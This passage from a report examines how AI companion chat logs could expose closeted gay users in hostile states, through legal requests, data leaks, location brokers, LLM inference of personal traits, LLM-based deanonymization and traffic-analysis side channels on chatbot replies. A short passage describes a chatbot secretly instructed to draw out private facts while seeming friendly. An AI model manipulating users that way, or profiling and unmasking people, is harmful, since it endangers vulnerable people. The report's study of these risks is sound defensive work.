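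The counts also leave out most of the companion market. A prosecutor who wants chats from a wrapper app would normally write to the company that runs the app, even if OpenAI's model wrote the replies. Anthropic encourages this, since it wants governments to request customer data from the customer where possible. That is sensible when the customer is an insurance company with its own lawyers, but if the customer is a closeted user in a hostile state, it would send the police directly to him.

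### How far a promise to respect human rights holds

OpenAI will disclose data under legal process only if the process is "consistent with international human rights laws, principles, and norms". A court order from Dakar that openly named Moussa's offence would clearly fail this test. OpenAI could refuse it with little risk, because Senegal has few ways to punish a company in San Francisco.

The promise is weaker when the order hides its purpose. OpenAI's staff see only what the police write, and an investigator who expects a refusal has reason to cite blackmail, fraud or HIV instead. In Senegal, police have arrested men who came to report blackmail, so the same file may involve both a real extortion case and the persecution of the man who reported it.

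The promise also can't stop a court with power over the company from getting chats. An American judge who orders OpenAI to hand them over can punish it for refusing, and "international norms" would be a poor defence in a state where the conduct is a crime. If the company opened an office in a hostile country, a court there could threaten to punish its local staff for refusing.

The promise also applies only to legal process. OpenAI's policy lists emergencies as a separate ground for disclosure, without the human rights condition, though the company may well consider human rights anyway.

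A company can face consequences for breaking a published promise. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a summary for compliance lawyers, notes that the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can act against deceptive disclosures of personal data to governments. But someone would have to learn of the disclosure first, and an order can forbid the company to tell the user. Without figures by country, users can only trust the people who read the requests to keep the promise. Users have even less protection with a small companion app that has no published policy and no lawyer to recognise a disguised request.

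### Offices, licences and Russia's register

A government whose request abroad fails can try to bring the company under its own jurisdiction. It can demand that the company open a local office, whose staff police can arrest, or get a licence, which officials can withdraw. It can also require the company to store data on servers inside the country, so that the government no longer has to request the data from abroad.

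Russia has the most direct method. A 2016 law, commonly called the Yarovaya law, applies to telephone companies and to internet services on a state register of "organizers of information dissemination". Registered services must store users' messages, voice recordings, images and video for six months and metadata for three years. They must also give the Federal Security Service (FSB) access to this data.

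The law was written with messaging in mind, but its metadata rules cover receiving, transmitting, delivering and processing messages, all of which a companion service does. If a Russian user told a registered companion in January that he had been at a raided gay club, the service would have to keep his words until July, even if he deleted the chat in the app. It would also have to keep the record of when and from where he wrote for three years.

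That is worse for the user than an ordinary warrant, because the service has to store everyone's messages before anybody is under suspicion. Meduza notes that the UN convention does not require its members to store every citizen's traffic, though they must be able to carry out surveillance of particular users for one another.

A foreign company can stay off the register and accept that Russia may block it. The FSB then can't get users' chats from the company, but if Russia does block it, users need a way around the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), an app that hides where their traffic goes.

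### AlienChat, a state reading companion chats

The clearest documented case of police reading companion chats comes from Shanghai. Two developers launched AlienChat, an emotional companionship app, in 2023. When police arrested the developers in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid. The case began when users reported the app, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026).

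*“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), from the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报), reports that investigators examined 12,495 chats from a random sample of 150 paying users. The local police assessed the chats themselves and judged 3,618 of them (29%) obscene. Those chats came from 141 of the 150 users, so almost everyone in the sample had written or received something that could count as evidence of a crime.

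Prosecutors charged the developers but not the users. Yan Erpeng, a law professor quoted in South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), questioned punishing only the people who supplied the tool. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, some users gave testimony, so somebody had linked at least a few accounts to real people. Press reports give no sign that police were looking for gay users or outed anyone.

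The trial court convicted the developers in September 2025 of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced them to four years and 18 months respectively. It relied partly on their instructions to the model to expect "explicit sexual content". The defence argued that the developers had wanted livelier conversation, that the foreign models behind the app tended to produce such material anyway, and that a private chat between one person and a machine harmed nobody.

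On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court rejected the appeal and left the sentences unchanged, but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating". The trial court had accepted that one-to-one chats did not amount to dissemination. The appeal court may have meant that sending a reply to a single user is enough to count as dissemination under Chinese obscenity law. If so, a court elsewhere might reason the same way about "promoting" homosexuality and hold a company liable for its chatbot's sympathetic reply.

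AlienChat was a wrapper app that sent its users' messages to models abroad. Using foreign models protected nobody, because the app kept its own records of the chats and its developers were in China. Prosecutions like this also lead to more automatic checking of what users write on other apps. South China Morning Post reports that Chinese developers have since extended their lists of sensitive words and strengthened their filters.

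The larger companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent instead pulled their companion apps after China's companion rules took effect in July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*. Users looking for a replacement may find a foreign service or a small unregistered one like AlienChat, and the two carry very different risks.

### Senegal, Russia and China compared

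For a user in any of these countries, the laws that protect the log depend on where the operator is located. The table is based on a case in which police want chats about a same-sex relationship between consenting adults.

| User in | Operator in the United States | Operator in the user's own country | Operator in a third country with similar laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Police must ask; an honest request for the chats should fail | A domestic order is enough | That government may choose to help |
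| Russia | Police must ask; the state may block the service instead | A registered service must already store messages and share them with the FSB | That government may choose to help |
| China | Police must ask; users may need a way around blocking | Police can obtain the chats directly, as with AlienChat | That government may choose to help |

Same-sex relationships are not a crime in China, so a Chinese request for chats about one would normally need another charge, such as obscenity. The developers of AlienChat could face that charge because the material was for sale. A user who published his role play, as writers of gay erotica do, would be at greater risk of the charge than one who kept it private.

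An American operator is the best of the three for Moussa. It is also the one where he has least to do with the legal system, because the police can avoid every rule in this section by making him unlock his phone. He would be worse off if the company stored chats on servers in a hostile country, or if he switched to an app whose operator was based in one.

Users cannot always choose an American service, however, because American companies restrict where they offer them. Anthropic, for example, may close accounts that break its rules on supported regions, so a user who gets around a restriction with a VPN risks losing the account. A user who gives up may turn to a local app, whose chats the police can obtain with a domestic order.

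## Leaks, breaches and sold data

An American company that refuses to give Moussa's chats to Senegalese authorities protects him only if nobody can get the chats another way. Several chatbot companies have left chats open to anyone who knew where to look, and thieves have published user records from at least two companion platforms.

### The usual mistakes

A chatbot app mostly displays records from a database on someone else's computer. The database should check on every request whether the person asking is allowed to see the record. In the best-documented leaks, the developer had left that check off or set it so loosely that anyone could pass.

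Many small apps keep their data on Firebase, a Google service that saves developers from running their own servers. Each app's "security rules" control who can read what. If a developer leaves the rules public, anyone with the project's web address can read, change or delete the data, as Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) explains. Restricting access to signed-in users may not help, because strangers can often sign themselves in.

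Message streams can be open in the same way. Some apps pass messages between their parts through a Kafka broker, which Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) compares to a post office. If the broker has no password, anyone can connect and read the messages.

Developers also leave keys inside the app, where anyone who downloads it and takes it apart can find them. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a chatbot on Google Play whose code contained the developer's OpenAI token and a private key to its Google Cloud account. The private key opened an invoicing system. Oversecured did not show that it opened chats, though it might if the developer kept them in the same project. A flaw in another app, a voice companion, let any other app on the phone run code inside the chat window and read the chat history.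 Oversecured, which sells app scanning, did not name the apps because the developers had not fixed them, so outsiders can't check its findings.

These mistakes seem to be common. A researcher who calls himself Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the Firebase error in 103 of them. The share among all apps could be different, since nobody has explained how he chose the 200. According to heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*, Apple's review apparently looks mainly at the app and not at the servers behind it. The review is therefore unlikely to catch the error.

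### What leaked and who took it

Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat were companion apps from one Hong Kong developer. In late August 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found that the apps' Kafka broker had no password. Anyone who connected could see what each user had written to which chatbot and what it had replied. Heise's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* reports that the developer closed off access on 19 September and that both apps have since disappeared from the stores.

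The leak covered more than 400,000 people, 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos. It contained no names or email addresses but did include IP addresses and device identifiers. Nobody knows whether anyone accessed the data before Cybernews did.

A larger leak came from Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot made by a company called Codeway. The app runs on models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the leak exposed Codeway's own copy of the chats. Harry told 404 Media, for *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, that he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Each user's file held their complete chat history, with timestamps, and the name they had given the chatbot. He extracted a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. Codeway fixed the error within hours of hearing about it.

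Accounts of this leak disagree on its size. TechRadar's *Welcome to the ‘AI slop’ security crisis*, citing the security firm CovertLabs, reports that it exposed 380 million messages from 18 million users, along with phone numbers and email addresses. For Moussa, the phone numbers matter more than the exact total. Anyone who copied the file could pick out numbers starting with +221, Senegal's country code, and search those users' chats for the word "gay".

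In April 2026, a 2.1-gigabyte database taken from MyLovely.AI, an "AI girlfriend" platform, appeared on a dark web forum with the email addresses of about 106,000 users. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that the database included 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of them tied to user IDs. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026) adds that a few records included Discord or X usernames. Published descriptions mention prompts for generating images but not conversations with the AI girlfriends, so a confession typed into the chat may not be in the file.

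Cuties AI, a similar platform, leaked a more dangerous kind of record. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026), the data on a public hacking forum included 144,000 email addresses, image prompts and a stated preference for "female or trans". A man who is attracted to trans women may not consider himself gay, but police in Dakar are unlikely to make that distinction. They could also sort the whole file by that field without reading any prompts.

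404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that a hacker stole users' email addresses and sexual prompts from the companion site Muah.ai.

| Service | Cause | People affected | What could identify them | Who is known to have copied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | Open message stream | Over 400,000 | IP address, device identifier | Nobody besides the researchers |
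| Chat & Ask AI | Firebase error | 18 to 25 million | Email address, phone number, name | The researcher, who took a sample |
| MyLovely.AI | Not made public | About 106,000 | Email address, some usernames | Whoever posted it, and visitors to the forum |
| Cuties AI | Not made public | About 144,000 | Email address, display name, avatar | Whoever posted it, and visitors to the forum |

The number of people affected by a leak is a poor guide to the danger to each person. Chattee and GiMe exposed roughly 108 messages per user, compared with 12 for Chat & Ask AI, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Companion users write more, so their leaked logs contain more to find.

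Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether a breach includes their email address, classes the MyLovely.AI and Cuties AI breaches as sensitive, so it shows results for them only to someone who can prove they control the address. A user's brother therefore can't type in the user's address to see whether he had an account, but he could still find out if he got hold of the breached file.

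### Chats made public through share links

Users also publish chats themselves, sometimes without realising it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let a user create a link to a conversation and send it to a friend. Search engines indexed many of these links, and public web archives kept copies.

In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 100,342 such conversations for *Chatbot Confessions*, a paper in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. They removed the chatbots' replies, replaced obvious identifiers such as email addresses with placeholders, and used a language model on their own computer to look for private information. It flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Locations and names were the most common finds, and health details made up only about 3%.

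The researchers left sexual orientation out of their categories, reasoning that people rarely state it directly and that judging hints is subjective. The study therefore can't show how many people outed themselves through a shared link, but it does show how often a shared chat contains clues to who wrote it, which an investigator would also need.

The share of conversations containing private information is probably higher than 8%. Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations by hand, including 117 that the model had passed as clean. They found private information in 31 of those 117, often a job title or employer. If the 117 were typical of all the chats the model passed, the true share would be about 31%. It is uncertain how typical they were, but the missed details would narrow "a man at work" to one office.

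Long conversations were riskier. The model detected private information in 20% of those above about 15,000 characters, and 60% of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users grow more trusting as they talk, as people do with each other, but note that solving a problem may require more personal detail toward the end. Someone who shares a long chat for a funny exchange near the start could easily forget what comes later.

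The links in the study no longer work because the platforms changed the feature or removed old chats after public complaints. The researchers also promised to delete their copies, but anyone else who collected the pages in the summer of 2025 may still have them.

### From a leaked record to a name

Suppose Moussa's app leaks the way Chattee did, and a stranger downloads the line "I think I am in love with a man at work" with a time, an IP address and a device identifier. To find out who wrote it, he has to match the IP address or device identifier to a name in another source. He can then tell the police or Moussa's family, or write to Moussa and ask for money.

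| Identifier in the leak | How it can lead to a name | Where the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | It often contains the name; if not, older leaks and social media profiles may link it to one | Moussa used a spare address and never used it elsewhere |
| Phone number | A messaging profile may show a name and photo; police can ask the operator | The number belongs to someone else |
| Device identifier | Another leak or a data broker's file has the same identifier next to a name | Only this developer's apps can see that identifier |
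| IP address | The internet provider's records show which customer used it at that time | Outsiders can't see those records, and mobile customers often share an address |
| Details in the chat | An employer, a district and an aunt's name may fit only one person | The details are invented or too common |

Police can order a local operator to name the customer behind a phone number or IP address, much as Tunisian investigators obtained call records. A blackmailer can't do this, but he doesn't always need a name. If he has Moussa's email address, he can demand payment and quote chats that Moussa will recognize as his own. He can't contact Moussa with only an IP address.

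Searching leaked data for a known person is much easier than searching it for strangers. A colleague who already suspects Moussa and knows his email address can look him up in the MyLovely.AI file in seconds. Finding a stranger among 25 million Chat & Ask AI users would require filtering by country, searching in French and Wolof, discarding the role play and then tracing whoever was left. A security service might do this, but an ordinary police station probably would not.

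As far as anyone knows, only researchers copied the data in the two largest leaks, so it never reached anyone who would use it to out people. In the MyLovely.AI and Cuties AI breaches, criminals had both the email addresses and the sexual content. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* warns that users could face sextortion (threats to publish sexual material unless the victim pays). The warning is reasonable, but none of the reports on these breaches describes a user who was extorted or outed. Victims have good reasons to keep quiet, especially in countries like Jordan, where police have arrested people who reported blackmail.

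### A priest, a dating app and a data vendor

Gay dating apps have had similar security failures. In 2019 the company behind Jack'd, an app for gay and bisexual men, agreed to pay New York State $240,000 over private photos, some of them nude, that it had left exposed on the internet. A researcher had warned the company a year earlier. Unlike text, a photo of a man's face can identify him without the matching described above.

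The best-documented outing through app data relied on commercially available data and involved no security failure. In July 2021 Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops after The Pillar, a Catholic news site, told the conference what it had found in that data. The data gave a number for each phone, the apps that phone used, and its location at particular times, but no names.

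The Pillar's *Pillar Investigates* (2021) explains how the site linked one of those numbers to him. One phone repeatedly appeared at the bishops' staff residence and headquarters, and at meetings he attended. It also appeared at his family's lake house, near his relatives' homes, and at an apartment in his hometown where records listed him as a resident. Few people, if any, could have been at all the same places. The Pillar then found that the same phone had also been at gay bars and had sent signals from Grindr almost daily during parts of 2018 to 2020.

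The people involved dispute how The Pillar got the data. In *Burrill v. Grindr, Complaint for Damages*, the priest alleges that a private foundation, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, bought his Grindr data and passed it on. He also alleges that Grindr misled users by claiming not to sell their data. LGBTQ Nation's *Priest allegedly visited gay bathhouses. His Grindr data outed him* (2024) reports that the foundation's president denied giving The Pillar any information, and that The Pillar said it had legally obtained data that a vendor was selling. *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app* reports that a court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the full story is less likely to become public.

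The method would work on Moussa if a broker had data from his phone, and it would be cheaper than searching a leak. Most people spend their nights at one address and their working days at another, and very few share both with anyone else. The police already know where Moussa lives and works, so they could pick out his phone. Signals from a dating app would then out him, though signals from a companion app would show only that he uses one. The data in the priest's case contained no messages, and none of the broker cases described below involved chat logs. Many privacy policies don't rule out selling companion chats, but no one has documented a trade in them.

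### What regulators did afterwards

The week the priest resigned, *Priest outed via Grindr app highlights rampant data tracking* (O'Brien and Bajak, 2021) reported that little in American law stopped anyone from outing others the same way. Norway's data protection authority was already investigating Grindr, and in December 2021 it fined the company 65 million kroner for passing users' data to advertisers without valid consent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against data brokers rather than Grindr.

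In August 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Kochava, which had sold location data from hundreds of millions of phones. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026), the FTC alleged that Kochava also collected names, home addresses, emails and phone numbers and linked them to people's movements. A customer of such a service wouldn't need to work out a phone owner's identity from location data, as The Pillar did.

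In January 2024 the FTC settled with another broker, X-Mode, and banned it from selling data on visits to sensitive locations such as clinics and places of worship. X-Mode also had to make sure its customers did not link its data to gay bars or LGBTQ+ services, or use it to identify anyone.

The FTC then brought a case against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which claimed to collect 17 billion signals a day from around a billion devices. That is about three times the US population, so many of the devices must be abroad. According to Biometric Update's *FTC cracks down on two data brokers*, the complaint cited the priest's outing as an example of the harm such data can do. Yet the list of protected places that the FTC published with the proposed order does not include gay bars or LGBTQ+ services. The final order of January 2025 also lets the companies continue to use or sell sensitive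 location data in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement (FTC, 2025).

The Kochava case ended in a settlement in May 2026. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, points out that the settlement's definition of sensitive locations omits places that mainly serve LGBTQ+ people. The definition in the X-Mode order omitted them too, but that order protected them through its rules for customers. Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, written by former FTC officials, criticises the settlement for stopping Kochava from selling sensitive location data but not from using it. Some states, including Virginia and Connecticut, have gone further and banned the sale of precise location data, whatever place it shows, with limited exceptions.

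These protections do almost nothing for Moussa. The X-Mode and Kochava orders both define sensitive locations as places "within the United States", so a broker could sell data on who visits an HIV clinic in Dakar without breaking the orders' bans on selling sensitive location data. The US government has also moved to stop brokers from selling data to buyers tied to Russia, Iran and China, but those rules protect Americans' data.

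### Whether governments use this data against gay people

Governments buy app data. Records that the American Civil Liberties Union published in 2022 show that US immigration and border agencies bought phone location data from Venntel and Babel Street. Venntel's marketing described tracking one "VIP" device for 90 days and working out where its owner slept, where they worked and which government buildings they visited. Police looking for gay men could use the same method to trace phone owners to gay bars.

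No government is known to have prosecuted anyone for homosexuality with leaked or purchased app data. No such prosecution appears in the FTC's cases, the reports on the chatbot leaks, or the police cases from the Middle East, North Africa and Senegal. Searching a seized phone takes little effort and gives a court evidence to examine, whereas location data would show only that a phone had been near a bar.

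Purchased data would be most useful to police at the beginning of a case, when they choose whom to stop, and its use would be hardest to detect then. Police who found a man this way could seize his phone and build the file from what was on it. If they recorded how the case began, they might write "information received", which they would also write after a call from a neighbour.

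## Working out a person's orientation from text and traffic

Even if Moussa had been more careful and never typed that he was in love with a man, his log would still mention the colleague who makes him laugh, the aunt who has stopped asking about marriage and the brother who mustn't borrow his phone. A friend who read it all might guess his orientation. Language models can now make such guesses cheaply enough to cover thousands of people. A government that can't get the log can still watch the encrypted connection that carries it.

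Researchers have tested these methods mostly on forum posts, invented conversations and harmless topics. None of the studies below tried to find out which real companion users are gay.

### Guessing a trait from ordinary text

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine language models to infer eight facts about each writer: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. When one commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, where drivers make that turn. The models worked about 240 times faster than people, at a hundredth of the cost. Commercial tools that strip names and places from text did not prevent these inferences, because slang and context remained.

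The researchers could not ask the Reddit users for the right answers, so they read the profiles and used their own conclusions, which covered 1,184 of a possible 4,160 facts. The 85% therefore measures how often a model agrees with a careful human reader when that reader could find an answer. It doesn't apply to people whose posts revealed nothing.

Later systems are more thorough. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system of four AI agents that collect someone's posts, extract facts and check them against each other. On invented profiles with known answers, the GPT-5 version got sex right 96% of the time, age 85% and income 79%. An earlier version compiled an average of 86 facts about each of 250 real Reddit users. Profiling one Twitter user with GPT-4 cost about 59 cents.

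*GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system with similar accuracy that also cites the posts behind more than 98% of its guesses. In an interrogation, an officer wouldn't have to trust the program's guess, because he could read the cited posts to Moussa and watch his reaction.

Neither the Reddit test by Staab and colleagues nor the accuracy tables of Du and colleagues include sexual orientation, and results on age or location can't show how accurately it can be inferred. Few forum users try to hide what city they live in, but a closeted man may have spent years learning which remarks to avoid, and he may write no differently from a straight man.

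Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could infer sexual orientation from a chat. They took 240 profiles from a national American health survey and had one model play each person, talking about their troubles with another model. They told the model playing the person to treat personal details as private. A model that saw only the conversation then tried to guess 21 traits. It guessed orientation in 43 of the 240 conversations and was right in 40 of them.

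The 93% score is weak evidence of danger to gay users, because most American adults are straight and a program that always answered "straight" might have scored nearly as well. The most complete profile the model reconstructed was of a married mother, whom it correctly labelled as straight, an easy guess. Judging the danger would require knowing how many of the gay users the model recognised and how many straight users it called gay, and neither can be worked out from the 93% alone.

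The conversations were also artificial. A language model playing a gay man may use the same stereotypes that another model uses to recognise one. But real people may reveal more. When Wang and colleagues ran the same test on transcripts of real counselling sessions, the model guessed at orientation in 32% of them, compared with 18% of the invented chats, though nobody could check whether the guesses from the real sessions were right.

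### Errors that follow stereotypes

The study closest to Moussa's situation uses real chatbot logs, some from countries that punish gay people. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which a program found an explicit statement about the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

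The model's guesses were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for identifying more members of a group and mistaking fewer other people for them. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. For country and gender, the first 5% of a person's messages was typically enough.

The model made systematic mistakes, tending to treat technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American and current interests as a sign of youth. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men and placed many Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over.

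Zaman and Garimella did not try to infer orientation, but their result on gender matters here because a message about a boyfriend outs only a male writer. A model like theirs could misclassify a female software engineer in Lahore as a man because she asks ChatGPT about her code, and then as gay because she asks about her boyfriend. It could also misclassify a gay man as a woman and so label him straight. Their model recognised 89% of the men, so the second error would be less common in a similar group, but it would protect people only because they didn't fit a stereotype.

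Their data also show that people rarely state their orientation to a general assistant. Of 1.24 million messages, about 429,000 contained personal information, and 0.11% of those, roughly 470 messages, disclosed a sexual orientation. About 7,300 concerned sex or dating. Someone searching such logs for gay users would have to rely mostly on hints. Companion app logs probably contain more disclosures and more hints, because the apps invite talk about relationships.

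Models can also have skewed defaults about orientation. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models by having them describe invented people, and all four made the overwhelming majority gay, bisexual or otherwise not straight. GPT-4o mini did so for 93% of 500 men. Inventing a character is a different task from judging a real person's messages, so this doesn't prove that the models would mislabel real users at a similar rate. But nobody should assume that a model has a realistic baseline for how common gay people are.

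Anyone can still ask a model to judge a person's orientation. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) used a model to label Twitter users as belonging to the LGBT community or not, based on their profiles and tweets. The purpose was to tell hostile slurs from reclaimed ones, and the labeling took only a short prompt. An interior ministry could use the same prompt to look for LGBT people.

A person's orientation can also be inferred from what other people reveal. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) tested this on a social network, predicting users' orientation from what others had disclosed. Gay men made up about 4% of users and were hard to identify when only a tenth of all users had shared their orientation. But as more people shared theirs, the risk to gay men who kept quiet rose 12 times as fast as it did for straight men. Similarly, if a friend tells his companion chatbot that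 Moussa has a boyfriend, the log can expose Moussa even if he is careful with his own phone.

Whoever controls a chatbot can also instruct it to draw out personal facts. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to do this while appearing merely friendly, and found that the models of 2023 were already capable of it, though they did not include orientation among the facts. Police can't pose as another user on a companion app, but the person who writes the chatbot's instructions can have it ask Moussa why he never mentions a girlfriend. A state that ran its own companion app, or could give orders to the company behind one, could use this for something close to entrapment.

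### Putting a name to an unnamed log

An inference about an anonymous writer is of limited use to police until they know who the writer is. They may be able to identify the writer from a leaked email address or phone number, as the previous section described. Without one, they can look for a person whose life matches the details in the log, which language models have made much easier.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify scientists from interviews about their work. An AI had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. The researchers gave the agent profiles of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 and, as far as the researchers could judge, got nine right. It refused or gave no answer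 for the other 22.

These transcripts are closer to companion chats than forum posts are, because they also record a person answering a machine's questions at length. But scientists publish under their own names, and a description of a project can lead directly to a paper with the scientist's name on it. Moussa's feelings about his colleague don't match anything on the web, but his ministry, district and job would narrow the search, and police might then identify him from a staff list.

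Lermen and colleagues ran a larger test in which there was plenty to compare. They looked for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. One model summarised what each person had revealed, a search picked the 100 most similar accounts, and stronger models chose a match or declined to. When the researchers set the system so that 99% of its matches would be correct, it found 45% of the people. An older method that compared lists of facts found 0.1%.

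The people in this test had linked their two accounts publicly before the researchers removed the links. They were not trying to hide, so the method would probably find fewer people who were. It also finds many more people when it has more text. Another test matched people by the films they had discussed in two sets of Reddit forums. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who talks to a companion every night for a year is much closer to the second group.

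Most writers in a leaked database will not be in the files a government holds, so a careless matching system would link many of them to the wrong people. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of those people, and 90% of the matches it made would be correct.

The system relies mainly on what people write about, so a man who changes his spelling but still mentions his ministry, his aunt and his lunch hour does little to hide his identity. Matching people by writing style alone is an older field called stylometry, and Lermen and colleagues suggest that combining the two approaches might work even better.

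Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who revealed sensitive information tended to withhold identifying details, and vice versa, which gives them some protection. Companion users seem to hold back less, judging by Ma and colleagues' interviews.

### What an encrypted connection gives away

Someone who has never seen a chat log can still learn about the chat from its network traffic. A language model generates its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most chatbots send each token to the phone as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length. An observer can't read the word "colleague", but can see that something nine characters long was sent and how long the next token took to follow.

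An observer who records a whole reply has the size of each packet and the gaps between packets. The model tends to answer similar questions in similar ways, so the patterns look alike, and a program trained on enough examples can learn to recognise a topic. Researchers call this traffic analysis. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an attack that Weiss and colleagues published in 2024 used packet sizes to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's replies and infer the topic of 53%.

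Timing alone can reveal habits. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of a messaging app user who sends bursts of messages late at night, which lets an observer guess when the user sleeps and perhaps who their closest friends are. In Moussa's case, the traffic might show that he talks to a companion app from eleven until one every night. That would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't reveal his orientation, because many straight men do the same.

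McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an observer could pick out questions on one chosen topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They put the questions to 28 models and recorded the encrypted replies. Then they trained programs to recognise the money laundering questions, and used wordings left out of the training data for the final test.

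The main score combines how many target questions a program catches with how often its alarms are correct. A perfect program scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 97%. Google's models resisted the attack better, with scores of 82% to 84%, and Amazon's better still, at 71% to 78%, possibly because these companies send tokens in larger groups.

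The researchers then estimated that if only one question in 10,000 concerned money laundering, then for the same 17 models the programs could catch a fifth of those questions without false alarms. Microsoft's public summary, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask about a monitored subject.

"Reliably" is too strong, because the test was too small to measure such rare errors. When the share of target questions caught rose from 20% to 50%, the estimated share of alarms that were correct fell from 100% to 10.5% for four models, three of them OpenAI's. A single false alarm in about 2,300 ordinary questions would produce that drop. The 100% figure therefore means only that the program raised no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. A program that raises one false alarm in every 5,000 ordinary questions would pass such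 a test more often than not. If one question in 10,000 were a real case, that program would raise about two false alarms for every real case. If it caught only a fifth of the real cases, it would raise about ten false alarms for each one it caught.

McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that their figures are projections. They also point out that a patient observer could do better by collecting more training data or watching the same person over many conversations.

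Orientation is also harder to detect than money laundering. If Moussa asked "Is it illegal to be gay in Senegal?", his question would resemble the ones in the experiment, and a program might learn to spot it. The line about the man at work would reveal less, because a woman who typed the same words would receive much the same reply, and a man who wrote about a woman at work might receive one of almost the same shape. The observer would learn only that somebody had asked for advice about love. The researchers didn't test companion apps, questions about sexuality, or French and Wolof.

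### Fixes, and why the internet provider matters

McDonald and Bar Or began warning companies in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the reply so that the piece's size no longer matches the word inside. Some other companies declined to act, and several never answered.

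In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft nevertheless considers the attack impractical once padding is added, and the researchers' own figures partly support that view. Against an unpadded model on which the attack scored 93%, catching even a tenth of the rare target questions would have meant that about 98% of the alarms were false.

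Padding at OpenAI may not help Moussa if he uses a wrapper app. OpenAI sends the padded reply to the app company's server, probably in the United States, and that server sends its own version to his phone. A Senegalese internet provider sees only the traffic between that server and his phone. Whether the reply is still padded there depends on the app's developer, who may never have heard of the problem. An app that sends each reply in one piece, like a text message, reveals only its total length, and many developers may have chosen that design because it looks more natural.

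Research on traffic analysis has continued since the fixes. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services* (2026) describes NetEcho, which reconstructs both questions and replies by comparing traffic with recordings made in advance, and AgentPrint, which infers facts about users from how they use AI agents over time. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that AgentPrint scored 0.87 out of 1 at identifying which agent had produced a recording. It also stresses that the observer needs a recording point on the traffic's path and separately trained programs for each provider, and gets only a probability.

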